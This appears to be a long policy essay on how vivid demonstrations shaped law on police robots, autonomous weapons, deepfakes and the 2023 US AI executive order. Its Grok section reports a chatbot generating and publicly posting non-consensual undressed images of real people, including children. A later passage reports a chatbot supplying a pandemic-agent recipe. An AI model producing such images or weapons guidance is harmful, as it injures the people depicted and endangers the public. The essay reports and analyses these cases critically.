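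Officials do not always reject a visible robot. In May 2023 the Los Angeles city council voted 8–4 to accept a $278,000 Spot robot dog offered by a police charity. Boston Dynamics' chief executive recalled in a statement to a US Senate forum that the hearings were contentious and lasted for hours, and that the council approved the robot with no votes to spare (Playter (2023), in *Written Statement of Robert Playter*). Opponents won a condition that the police report every quarter on how they use it.

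### San Francisco's vote on lethal robots

A 2021 California law requires elected officials to approve how local police use military equipment. San Francisco's police therefore had to submit a policy that covered their robots, none of which came with built-in weapons. On November 29, 2022, the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, voted 8–3 for a version that allowed officers to use the robots to kill.

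Under the policy, police could fit a remote-controlled robot with an explosive charge to "contact, incapacitate, or disorient violent, armed, or dangerous suspects" when lives were at stake. They had to use other means first, and only a few high-ranking officers could authorise the robot's use. Mayor London Breed supported the policy, arguing that police should be able to use technology that could end violence and save lives.

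A week later, after a public outcry, the supervisors voted to prohibit lethal use for now and sent the question back to a committee. The policy had not yet taken effect, because a San Francisco ordinance needs two votes. The second vote is usually a formality, but here the wait gave opponents a week to organise.

No robot had hurt anyone in San Francisco, and there was no local video. The nearest real case was in Dallas in 2016, when police used a robot carrying explosives to kill a gunman who had shot dead five officers. That robot did what the police intended. The killing also happened six years before the protest, so it cannot explain the protest's timing.

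The public reacted to a written policy, which the press summed up in the phrase "killer robots". The phrase evokes an image most people know from films. Playter told the Senate forum that controversy over police robots perhaps owes something to fictional "RoboCop" scenarios, but he sells the robots and has an interest in making the objections look fanciful. People can also object to remote killing on principle, or because they distrust the police, without having a film in mind. Both kinds of objection probably played a part, and we can't tell from the speed of the reversal how much each contributed.

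The policy was at least vivid in Nisbett and Ross's sense, because it was concrete and frightening and concerned the audience's own police. But a prepared proposal and an organised campaign had been enough for San Francisco to act against facial recognition, which has no physical form. In 2019 it became the first American city to ban official use of the technology. Pusic and Garon credit a campaign by the American Civil Liberties Union, which had been promoting local laws on police surveillance since 2016. By the time they wrote, 23 jurisdictions had adopted such laws.

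### A paintball gun on Spot

In February 2021, the month of the Bronx video, the art group MSCHF mounted a paintball gun on a Spot it had bought. It put the robot in a mock art gallery and let people take turns controlling it over the internet. The group wanted to make people think about armed robots in the hands of police and soldiers. The stunt was a vivid physical demonstration of misuse, since the robot worked exactly as its operators wanted. Boston Dynamics condemned it in advance.

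In October 2022 Boston Dynamics and five other robot makers, including the Chinese company Unitree, pledged not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others do so. Pusic and Garon report that Playter was worried about a few people who had drawn attention to their home-made attempts to arm commercially available robots, a description that fits mounting a paintball gun on a Spot.

Other displays do too, and some were more recent. In October 2021, the robot maker Ghost Robotics displayed a robot dog carrying a rifle at an army trade show, although that was a professional product. A widely shared video in July 2022 showed a robot dog firing a submachine gun. The pledge came three months after that video and 20 months after the stunt, so the video is more likely to be the immediate cause.

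The best evidence for a link is Playter's statement to the Senate forum. He said people had armed robots to make sensational videos, and that these had "generated widespread fear and condemnation" in the press, government and universities. He then presented the pledge and new legislation as responses. He did not name MSCHF. He was well placed to know what influenced the industry, and his account supports the claim that vivid videos in general did, but it does not show that MSCHF's stunt was necessary.

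Part of the policy also predated the stunt. According to Playter, the company's terms of sale had contained the same principles since it began selling robots. In 2022, competitors joined it in making a similar promise. The videos may have persuaded them that an armed robot from any one manufacturer would frighten customers away from all of them.

The legislation was a Massachusetts bill that Boston Dynamics had been working on with state lawmakers. It would prohibit making, selling or using a robot mounted with a weapon. It would exempt military systems and their contractors, as well as bomb squads that use robots to disable explosives. The bill was still a proposal when Playter described it in December 2023. It would change little for Boston Dynamics, which already forbade the practice, but it would bind competitors that had made no pledge. Evidence from the lawmakers would show whether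 they were responding to frightening videos or to a large local employer.

The pledge leaves a lot of room for armed robots. Pusic and Garon point out that the companies mentioned only general-purpose robots. A manufacturer also can't easily control what a buyer does. Playter told the forum he was surprised by a video of US Marines testing a Chinese-made robot dog armed with a rocket launcher.

### A film for diplomats

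Once activated, lethal autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention. Stuart Russell, the computer scientist whose CNN interview did well in the Existential Risk Observatory's tests, has campaigned for a treaty against them since 2013. He began with expert argument. Russell (2022) recounts giving dozens of presentations, including one to the UN weapons talks in 2015, and leading a delegation of scientists to the White House. In July 2015 he helped launch an open letter that 4,667 AI researchers and nearly 27,000 other people signed.

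Russell decided that this was not working after a meeting at the West Point military academy in 2016. A senior American defence official told the scientists there that he had considered their objections and there was no risk of accidentally creating Skynet, the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films. The campaigners had instead been warning that one person could launch millions of small weapons at once. In an interview for Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, Russell said he wanted a fictional account "that would convey the main ideas in a way no one could misunderstand".

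*Slaughterbots* is a film of just under eight minutes. Russell wrote the first outline, the British company Space Digital made the film, and the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, paid for it. In the film, an arms company's chief executive shows an audience a palm-sized drone that recognises faces, and the drone attacks a mannequin on stage. Unknown attackers then use swarms of these drones to murder members of the US Congress and hundreds of students.

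The film looks like a physical demonstration, but no drone flew in it. Russell told Crowder (2017), in an interview for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that even the drone in the executive's hand was computer-generated. Many of Russell's colleagues in AI still took the sales presentation for a real one. The film provides no evidence that such a weapon would work, whereas the Dawn Project's films at least record what a car did on one occasion. In April 2018 a Swiss government drone centre tested part of the idea by setting off a three-gram explosive charge against a model head, and concluded that a person would be very unlikely to survive.

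Diplomats saw *Slaughterbots* in Geneva in November 2017, at a meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particularly cruel or indiscriminate weapons. The film had more than 2 million views online by late December. *Real Life Terminators* (Blaxell, 2022) put its YouTube views at nearly 3.5 million in August 2022. Russell puts the total across the web at about 75 million. Both figures could be right, since copies circulated on other sites, but Russell does not explain how he reached his.

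The film changed press coverage. It led to dozens of news stories, and Russell noticed that stills from it gradually replaced pictures of the Terminator in articles about autonomous weapons. Its effect on public opinion is less clear. Ipsos polls found that 56% of respondents opposed such weapons in January 2017 and 61% in December 2018, but the two polls covered different sets of countries, and most respondents were already opposed before the film existed.

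The film did not persuade the Russian delegation, which most needed persuading. After Russell spoke at the Geneva meeting, the Russian ambassador angrily asked why they were discussing science fiction and said such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. Earlier that year, a Turkish company had unveiled the Kargu, an attack drone the size of a dinner plate. A 2021 UN report described Kargus hunting retreating fighters in Libya in 2020, but no treaty followed that incident either. Analysts dispute whether the drones chose their own targets.

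### Whether the film misled

Paul Scharre, a weapons expert at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), attacked the film a month after its release. In CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), he called it effective propaganda but a failure as an argument for a ban, because its polished production hid gaps in the logic. Mind Matters (2018) quotes the four assumptions on which Scharre thought the story depended:

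- Governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction.
- No effective defence against them exists.
- Governments cannot keep military weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can carry out large, coordinated attacks.

He rated these as questionable at best and fanciful at worst. He argued that armies were already developing ways to jam and shoot down small drones, and that something as simple as chicken wire could stop the ones in the film. He also doubted that a treaty would help, since terrorists could still build crude versions themselves.

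Russell and three co-authors replied in January 2018 that autonomous weapons could plausibly become weapons of mass destruction and that the history of arms control did not support Scharre's pessimism about bans. Russell had already told Crowder that he knew of no effective defence against large swarms, and that the US Navy's laser could shoot down only one drone at a time. He said a group with a few dozen drones might as well fly them by hand, so autonomy becomes important only with tens of thousands. Producing that many requires mass production, which he thought a treaty could prevent. His model was the Chemical Weapons Convention, which he argued keeps large quantities of chemical weapons off the market even though the recipes are easy to find.

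Events since then have supported parts of both positions. Armies in Ukraine use cheap drones in enormous numbers, mostly with human pilots, and hang nets over roads to stop enemy drones.

In his final contribution to the dispute, CNAS (2018), Scharre wrote that he and the film's makers agreed on what was technically possible but disagreed about how human institutions would respond to it. The film shows one future in which defences fail, stockpiles leak and terrorists coordinate but, like the mannequin films, doesn't show how likely that future is. If the four assumptions were independent and each had an even chance of being true, the chance of all four being true would be only one in 16.

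This is a fair objection to using the film as a forecast. It is a weaker objection to a treaty, which could be worth having even if the chance of disaster is one in 16. The argument for a treaty also doesn't depend on terrorists using the weapons, since a government could use them itself.

### The weapons talks up to November 2026

CCW members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. In December 2016, almost a year before the film, they decided to set up a formal group of experts. The film premiered at the group's first meeting, which ended with an agreement to keep talking. Russell told Crowder soon afterwards that the odds of a ban within ten years were below 50/50.

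Support for a treaty has grown since then. Russell counted 30 countries in favour in early 2022. By November 2026 the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 that supported binding rules or were open to negotiating them, a looser test than Russell's. The UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on the subject in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and another a year later by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions.

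On October 29, 2026, the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, passed a non-binding resolution calling on the CCW to start negotiating an instrument. The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, as Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against.

The decision was up to the CCW's 128 member states, which act by consensus. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had asked for a draft treaty text in 2027, after 25 days of negotiation (Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). A Peruvian ambassador due to chair the committee on the issue proposed finishing a year later. The United States wanted voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war were enough.

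On November 21 the CCW's review conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the experts will instead draft an "instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and governments will only then decide whether to make it binding. Switzerland, which presided, called this a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate for binding rules. The ten years in Russell's forecast will be over before the drafting is finished.

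The voting record contains no evidence that the film caused the growth in support. The first General Assembly resolution came six years after the film's release, and by then drones had become central to the war in Ukraine. A lack of public support has not been the obstacle. A 2026 survey for the Future of Life Institute found that 94% of British respondents wanted a treaty to control AI weapons, though the Institute funded the film and campaigns on the issue.

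The consensus rule makes agreement difficult, but CCW members have reached it before. In 1995 they banned lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used them widely and without a famous film to build support. Few armies considered those lasers essential, whereas the United States and Russia expect autonomous weapons to be very important.

Russell's preferred precedent, the American renunciation of biological weapons, did not involve a film either. In 1966 American biologists and chemists warned President Lyndon Johnson that these weapons would become cheap and widespread. President Richard Nixon became convinced that they would reduce American security and renounced them in 1969. The experts' argument succeeded because it appealed to the interests of a country that already had nuclear weapons. Russell made a similar appeal to American interests over autonomous weapons in 2015 but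 did not persuade the American delegation.

### Cheap decisions and costly ones

| Case | Who could decide | What the decision cost | Whether it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's robot dog | The police department, under the mayor | The rest of a $94,000 contract | Two years |
| San Francisco's lethal robots | A majority of 11 supervisors | No money, and a power that police had never used there | Provisional, with the question back in committee |
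| The pledge against armed robots | Six companies, each for itself | Little for Boston Dynamics, which already had the policy | Still company policy in December 2023, when the bill was not yet law |
| A treaty on autonomous weapons | 128 states, any of which could block it | Weapons that major powers want | No treaty after 12 years of talks |

These results fit the number of people who had to agree, and what they would have to give up, much better than they fit the amount of vivid material. *Slaughterbots* was made to persuade officials and shown to them in person, yet the least legal change followed it. San Francisco's supervisors reversed themselves within a week, although there was no footage or demonstration to watch.

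Four well-known cases cannot prove that pattern, and Los Angeles is a partial exception. Its council would have lost nothing by refusing the donated robot, yet it accepted the robot by the narrowest possible margin. When little would be lost either way, local politics can settle the decision, and a video or a frightening phrase may be enough to tip a close vote.

Decisions that take little effort to make are also easy to reverse. It took only a new mayor to bring New York's robots back, and a company can drop a pledge without anyone's approval. The POST Act took three years to pass and drew less attention than Digidog, but it gave the robots' opponents a legal basis for their complaint in 2023.

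## Sexual deepfakes and a cloned president's voice

A deepfake is a realistic fake picture, video or recording of a real person, made with AI. It can do lasting harm, whereas New York's robot dog, a large machine on a public street, hurt nobody. Deepfakes are a good test of whether a demonstration has to be physical to move policy, because the harm is vivid and has a victim but happens on screens and over phone lines. Officials have encountered deepfakes in several forms since 2018, from a comedian's staged warning to fake nudes of schoolgirls, and the legal results have varied just as widely.

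### Warnings without a victim

The word "deepfake" comes from a Reddit user called "deepfakes", who in late 2017 posted pornographic videos with actresses' faces on other women's bodies. In Washington, though, the early alarm was mostly about politics and national security. In April 2018 the news site BuzzFeed and the film-maker Jordan Peele released a video in which Barack Obama appears to insult Donald Trump. The screen then splits to show Peele doing the voice, and the fake Obama urges viewers to be careful about what they trust online. The staged demonstration was memorable, but it harmed nobody.

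Federal law barely changed. Senator Ben Sasse introduced a bill against malicious deepfakes in December 2018, but it lapsed within weeks. The House Intelligence Committee held a hearing in June 2019, shortly after someone slowed down a video of Speaker Nancy Pelosi to make her sound drunk. That December, Congress used the annual defence act to order intelligence reports on foreign deepfakes and authorise a prize of up to $5 million for detection tools, but it did not require anyone to stop making or hosting deepfakes.

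Some states did more in 2019. Virginia added fake images to its law against sharing intimate pictures without consent, Texas banned deceptive deepfake videos in the month before an election, and California passed laws on both.

The federal warnings also had little to do with how people were using the technology. When the company Deeptrace counted deepfake videos online in 2019, it found that 96% were pornographic. The danger to democracy that Peele's film illustrated was still mostly hypothetical. Pornographic deepfakes were already harming women, but no famous film had illustrated that harm.

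### From a Texas school to the White House

On October 2, 2023, Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Aledo, Texas, woke up to frantic texts from a friend. A fellow student had used AI to turn ordinary photos of Berry and two friends into fake nudes. Within a day, fakes of nine girls were circulating at the school. The student had set up Snapchat accounts to share them, and Snapchat left the accounts up for months after the families first complained.

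The Texas Tribune's *A Texas teen was the victim of fake AI nudes* describes how the case reached Congress. Berry's mother, Anna McAdams, began writing to politicians in December 2023. Senator Ted Cruz's office replied in April 2024 and later flew her to Washington. After the family met Cruz, he had his staff contact Snapchat's owner, and the accounts came down. Cruz announced the Take It Down Act on June 18, 2024, according to ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act*. Berry spoke at the news conference and then campaigned for the bill on television and on Capitol Hill.

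The evidence that Berry influenced the law is unusually good. Cruz called her "the impetus for this bill". Politicians like to credit sympathetic constituents, but the law's text supports his claim. It addresses what went wrong in her case by giving platforms a deadline for removing an image after the victim complains. Cruz told the Tribune that it "should not take a sitting U.S. senator making a phone call" to get such pictures removed.

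Legislators heard a teenager describe what had happened to her. They did not need to see the fakes to be moved by them, and showing the fakes would have repeated the abuse. The Aledo case was not a focusing event in Birkland's sense, because few people outside the town knew of it until Berry and her mother spent months publicising it.

Melania Trump's role is harder to judge. She joined Cruz and several victims at a roundtable in March 2025, and Berry was her guest at the president's address to Congress that week. The House passed the bill 409 to 2 on April 28, and Donald Trump signed it on May 19. But according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes the House, Heads to President Trump's Desk*, the Senate had already passed the bill unanimously in the previous Congress. She had not yet campaigned for it in public. Congressional leaders had also put it into a spending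 package in December 2024 and dropped it only when the package collapsed. Her support probably got the bill a quicker vote in the House but is unlikely to have changed many votes.

### What the Act requires, and enforcement so far

The Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish, or threaten to publish, an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, whether the image is real or fake. A fake counts only if a reasonable person could not tell it from an authentic image. The maximum sentence is two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor. Platforms must let victims request removal and take down the image and known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request.

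The criminal part applied at once, while platforms had a year to prepare. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, began enforcing the removal duty on May 19, 2026. The FTC (2026) opened a complaints website and had already written to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, to remind them of the deadline. That week it also warned 12 sites that offer "nudify" tools, which turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. It told them they could face penalties of up to $53,088 per violation.

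The complaint against those 12 sites was that they gave victims no way to request removal. The Act does not ban the tools, so a site can apparently comply by adding a removal process and honouring requests.

The first person convicted under the Act, James Strahler of Ohio, received a 15-year sentence in September 2026. Cole (2026), in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, reported that his phone and other devices held over 3,000 abuse images, some real and some made with AI. The sentence is a poor measure of the Act's own force, because Strahler also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child sexual abuse, and the Act's maximum is far below 15 years. But the Act did give prosecutors a charge that fitted the fakes of adults, in a state that had no law specifically about deepfakes.

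### The robocall before the New Hampshire primary

Joe Biden heard a demonstration of voice cloning in 2023. On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters got a phone call in a fake version of his voice. It told them to stay home and save their vote for November.

Eighteen days later, on February 8, the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone services, announced a unanimous ruling that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. That law already required callers to get consent before using an artificial or prerecorded voice, so the ruling made most unsolicited calls with cloned voices illegal without a new statute.

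The commission had already opened an inquiry in November 2023 into how the 1991 law applied to AI, and 26 state attorneys general had backed this reading of it. The robocall probably sped up the ruling and may have made it unanimous, but a similar ruling was already likely.

Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the call, later said he had arranged it to warn the country about AI, and boasted that $500 had bought about $5 million worth of media attention and regulatory action. If that is true, the call was a staged demonstration, and a much more effective one than Peele's. But Kramer had an obvious reason to describe it that way after investigators identified him, and a warning does not usually leave its audience deceived. The commission fined him $6 million. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of the criminal charges in 2025.

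The call had much less effect on election law. In May 2024, a Senate committee approved a bill to ban deceptive AI content about federal candidates, but the full Senate never voted on it. That September, the Federal Election Commission decided not to write new rules on AI in campaign advertising. The call led to a quick ruling from the agency that already had a suitable law, but to nothing binding where a new law was needed.

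### Grok and the first weeks of 2026

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photos. Grok posted the results publicly in its replies. Victims included private citizens, famous actresses, Melania Trump, and children. *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) records how governments responded up to mid-January, and Ofcom (2026), the British communications regulator, gives the dates of later investigations.

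| Date in 2026 | Place | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| January 2 | France | Paris prosecutors confirm an investigation |
| January 3 | India | The IT ministry has demanded a report from X on how it will stop the images |
| January 5 | Britain | Ofcom demands an explanation from X |
| January 8 | European Union | The European Commission orders X to keep its documents on Grok until the end of the year |
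| January 10 | Indonesia | The government blocks Grok, the first country to do so |
| January 11 | Malaysia | The regulator restricts access to Grok |
| January 12 | Britain | Ofcom opens a formal investigation into X |
| January 14 | United States | X says Grok will no longer edit images of real people in revealing clothing, and California's governor calls for an investigation |
| January 15 | Canada | The privacy commissioner extends an investigation of X to cover xAI |
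| January 26 | European Union | The Commission opens a formal investigation |
| February 3 | Britain | The data protection regulator opens its own investigation |

Officials could act within days because they took all of these steps with powers they already had. X changed Grok after two countries had blocked it and a third had threatened a large fine, so pressure from regulators may have mattered as much as the public outcry.

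Undressing apps had existed for years, and on December 23 *Tech Policy Press*, which published Hendrix and Jahangir's list, had covered a study of 29 of them. The Grok images did much the same harm but drew far more attention, probably because they appeared publicly on one of the world's largest social networks, which has a famous owner, rather than on an obscure website.

The United States already had a federal law on the subject, but some other countries acted faster. Cruz called the images "a clear violation of my legislation", but the Act's duty on platforms would not take effect for another four months. By mid-January, no US federal regulator had officially responded.

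### An offence waiting for a start date

In Britain, we can see fairly exactly what the scandal changed. Sharing an intimate deepfake without consent was already a crime. The Data (Use and Access) Act received royal assent on June 19, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data (Use and Access) Act including new intimate image-related offences*. Section 138 made it an offence to create such an image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. But the section had no force until a minister signed regulations to start it.

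Other parts of the Act took effect in stages from August. Section 138 was not yet in force when the Grok images spread, and some critics accused the government of acting too slowly, according to Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images*. The justice minister Alex Davies-Jones signed the Ministry of Justice's *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* (2026) on January 15, and the offence took effect on February 6, nearly eight months after Parliament passed the Act.

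Davies-Jones (2026), in *Commencement of offences relating to the creation of deepfake intimate images*, told a parliamentary committee chair the same day that the issue had drawn "intense public concern in recent weeks". Levitt (2026), in *Intimate Image Abuse*, gave the House of Lords a more routine explanation for the timing, that the criminal justice system needs time to prepare for new offences. These explanations may both be true. The scandal could have brought the date forward by a few weeks if preparations were nearly complete, or by many months if they had stalled. Either way, it changed when the offence began but played no part in creating it.

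The scandal also exposed a gap in the Online Safety Act, Britain's law on harmful content. Ofcom could investigate X, where users share images with each other. It could not investigate how the separate Grok app created illegal images, because the law generally does not cover what a chatbot makes for a single user unless the result is pornographic or other users can see it. Even for pornography, the law only requires age checks.

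Parliament dealt with part of this in the Crime and Policing Act, which became law on April 29, 2026. According to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026), the Act requires companies to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a complaint and prevent people from uploading them again. The Act also criminalises nudification tools and is a step towards applying rules on illegal content to chatbots.

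The Grok images only partly explain these measures. *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (Hanson and Levitt, 2026) traces the ban on nudification tools to the government's December 2025 strategy on violence against women and girls and to an amendment by a member of the Lords. The technology secretary also told MPs that December that the government would look at how to regulate chatbots. The 48-hour rule is more clearly linked to the Grok images, which a UK government press release about the rule mentioned. However, the Take It Down Act has the same deadline, so ministers may have borrowed the idea from it.

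Enforcement has been much slower than legislation. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, but its case against X was still open in October, nine months after it began. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) records a decision that month to concentrate on illegal content and set aside the duties that protect children from pornography. The regulator had not yet made any finding against the company.

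### The European ban on nudification

The European Union's ban on nudification apps took effect on December 2, 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). It adds a new prohibited practice to the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. The ban covers realistic intimate images, video and audio of an identifiable person without their explicit consent, as well as child sexual abuse material, according to Faisal's *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (2026). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

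The ban affects more than specialist apps. According to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026), providers may not put an AI system on the European market without adequate safeguards against creating such material. Examples include safe prompt design and tools that detect abuse. A company with a general image generator must therefore consider misuse before release, which the Take It Down Act does not require.

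The evidence that the scandal changed the law is stronger in the EU than in Britain. The EU's ban on nudification came through the "Omnibus", a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025 to simplify the AI Act and postpone some of its duties. The original proposal did not include the ban. The Grok images spread while the Parliament and member states were still working on the text, and the Irish member Michael McNamara, who steered it through the Parliament, led the push to add one. The Omnibus might well not have included a ban if the scandal hadn't happened, though the ban would surely have taken longer if lawmakers had not already been working on a bill.

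One day after the ban began, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). That is too soon to judge enforcement, but the ban will be harder to enforce against small operators outside Europe than against X.

### Objections about free speech

The two members who voted against the Take It Down Act, Republicans Thomas Massie and Eric Burlison, argued that it could lead to censorship, and Massie called it "ripe for abuse". Advocacy groups objected to its vague wording and thought the 48-hour deadline too short for platforms to check whether a request is genuine. Trump gave critics an example of possible abuse in his address to Congress, when he said he would use the bill for himself because nobody got treated worse online.

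Cruz replied that people can say what they like but have no right to harm others. In a more specific defence, the Senate Commerce Committee pointed out that the crime requires someone to publish knowingly, and that a fake must look authentic, which should protect obvious satire.

These answers are good on the criminal offence but weak on the removal duty. A platform risks a penalty if it leaves up a real violation, but almost nothing if it removes a lawful picture by mistake. Suppose a complaint has only a 5% chance of being valid in a reviewer's judgment. If the FTC imposed the maximum penalty for every violation, ignoring the complaint would cost the platform about $2,650 on average. Deleting the picture costs almost nothing, so a cautious company will delete it. A penalty for false complaints would reduce this problem without weakening the protection for victims.

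Laws against the tools raise a different problem, because the tools also have lawful uses. In July 2026 xAI sued to block Minnesota's new ban on nudification technology, arguing that it violates free speech. Mike Masnick, who writes the technology blog Techdirt, had no sympathy for the apps or for Musk but thought the law was far too broad and probably unconstitutional. He added that a badly drafted ban lets Musk pose as a defender of the First Amendment. Public anger can make a law like this easy to pass without helping it survive in court.

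### Why Congress acted on this harm

Berry was a sympathetic victim, and her case explains why Cruz took up the subject and why the Act has a removal deadline. The identifiable victim effect is small in experiments, but Berry repeatedly appeared before legislators for almost a year. A sympathetic victim was not enough to guarantee a law, though. In January 2024, fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift reached tens of millions of people on X. Within days, senators introduced a bill to let victims of such fakes sue. The Senate passed it that July, but it lapsed because the House did not vote on it.

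Sexual deepfakes also fit an existing legal category. Nearly every state already prohibited sharing real intimate images without consent, and in 2022 Congress had given victims the right to sue. Thirty states explicitly covered sexual deepfakes. Cruz's bill extended the same principle to fakes and imposed a duty on platforms. The robocall ruling was even easier because the commission only had to decide that a cloned voice counts as artificial. Political deepfakes have no equivalent category in federal law, and rules about them restrict speech that American courts protect strongly.

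Courts also consider whether there is a real victim. Cole reports that in August 2026 a federal appeals court panel found that the First Amendment protects possessing AI-generated child abuse images at home if they depict no real child. The Take It Down Act avoids that problem because it covers only identifiable people.

Few organisations had a reason to fight the bill, and hardly anyone wants to be seen defending fake nudes of schoolgirls. More than 120 organisations supported the bill, including Meta, Google, Microsoft, TikTok and X. Complying cost large platforms little because they already had staff and software for removing prohibited images, and the bill put no limits on how anyone develops AI.

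The bill to let victims sue had most of the same advantages and still lapsed, as did the first version of the Take It Down Act. A familiar legal category and weak opposition seem to have made a law possible, while its timing depended on powerful sponsors and room in the legislative calendar. Vividness probably mattered most at the start, by getting Cruz interested.

These laws were easy to pass because their remedy was narrow, but that also makes them less useful to people worried about other dangers from AI. Britain's Labour government came to power in 2024 promising binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models, but it responded to Grok by changing the law on sexual offences and online content, which brought those rules no closer. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger over near-term harms will lead to safety testing that governments can later use against larger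 ones. The EU's demand for safeguards before release comes closest to that, but it covers only sexual images and was part of a package that the Commission had designed to make the AI Act less demanding.

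## Test tubes, cloned voices and open letters before the 2023 US executive order

The deepfake laws dealt with one kind of harm, while the executive order on AI that President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023, covered many, including biological weapons, fraud and biased hiring. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, and a later president can cancel it.

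In the months before Biden signed the order, he and his staff saw fake images, a cloned voice and a box of test tubes. They also read open letters, met scientists and negotiated with AI companies. Vivid displays and abstract arguments reached the same officials at about the same time. This overlap makes it possible to check which parts of the order match which input, but it also makes their effects hard to separate.

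### What officials saw

Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former UN weapons inspector, carried a small black box onto the White House grounds, where he was to brief officials on how chatbots might help terrorists. The box held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could start a pandemic if someone assembled them correctly, and an AI chatbot had given him the recipe, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024). The online essay *How to solve AI biosecurity* dates the visit to spring 2023.

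The test tubes were frightening physical props for a digital failure that had happened earlier, when the chatbot answered his questions. Officials could not tell from the tubes whether an amateur could use the contents, or whether a search engine would have been just as helpful.

Casagrande (2023) acknowledged this gap in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande*, which he gave to a Senate forum that December. It described the work his company, Gryphon Scientific, had done for the AI developer Anthropic since February. Chatbots often made mistakes, but they answered almost all of his team's questions about biological weapons accurately at least some of the time. In a small experiment by the research institute RAND, groups with a chatbot planned the operational side of an attack better than groups with only the internet, but did no better on the scientific side. He wrote that nobody had yet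 run a comparison large enough to show how much chatbots would help.

Biden's introduction to chatbots was more cheerful. In late March 2023 his science adviser, Arati Prabhakar, brought a laptop into the Oval Office to show him ChatGPT. Biden had just given Bruce Springsteen a medal and joked about a lawsuit between Springsteen's home state of New Jersey and Biden's home state of Delaware. Prabhakar's team had the chatbot explain the case as if to a first grader, then write a legal brief about it and a song in Springsteen's style. They also generated a picture of Biden's dog, Commander, behind the president's desk. Prabhakar described the session to Steven Levy of *WIRED*, in an interview shared by the newsletter Ben's Bites.

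The best-known account comes from Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff. *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) quoted him on the day of the signing. Reed said Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, bad AI poetry, and voice cloning that needs only three seconds of a person's speech. He called the president "as impressed and alarmed as anyone". The two men had also watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. Its villain is a rogue AI that sinks a submarine in the opening minutes, and Reed said if Biden hadn't already been worried, the film gave him plenty more to worry about.

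### What experts and companies told them

| Date in 2023 | Letter, meeting or agreement |
|---|---|
| March 22 | An open letter from the Future of Life Institute calls for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model |
| April 4 | Biden discusses AI with his council of science advisers |
| May 4 | Vice President Kamala Harris meets the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, and Biden drops in |
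| May 30 | A one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research group, calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war |
| June 20 | Biden meets experts in San Francisco |
| July 21 | Seven companies make voluntary commitments at the White House, including security tests before release and ways to mark AI-generated content |

The pause letter received tens of thousands of signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The May statement had fewer but more influential signatories, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

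Biden's public tone changed early. *Biden warns tech execs* (Miller, 2023) reported that at the April meeting he told technology companies to address the risks to society, the economy and national security. But the Oval Office demonstration and the pause letter had come within about ten days of each other, so his warning could have been a response to either, or to the popularity of ChatGPT. That was a much larger demonstration than Prabhakar's laptop one, since millions of people were already using ChatGPT at home.

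The June meeting brought together eight experts from academia and advocacy groups, according to Boak (2023). Biden told them to take as long as they needed. At other meetings, one scientist showed him how AI could model extreme floods, and a Nobel Prize-winning physicist explained how it might shed light on the origins of the universe. These presentations were also vivid, but they gave him reasons to encourage AI.

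### Biological risk and DNA screening

Laboratories can order custom-made DNA by mail, and some viruses can be rebuilt entirely from it. A supplier screens an order by checking it for dangerous sequences and confirming that the customer is legitimate. Biden's executive order told the White House science office to write a screening framework and required researchers, as a condition of federal funding, to buy from suppliers that follow it. It also commissioned two studies of how AI might increase biological risk.

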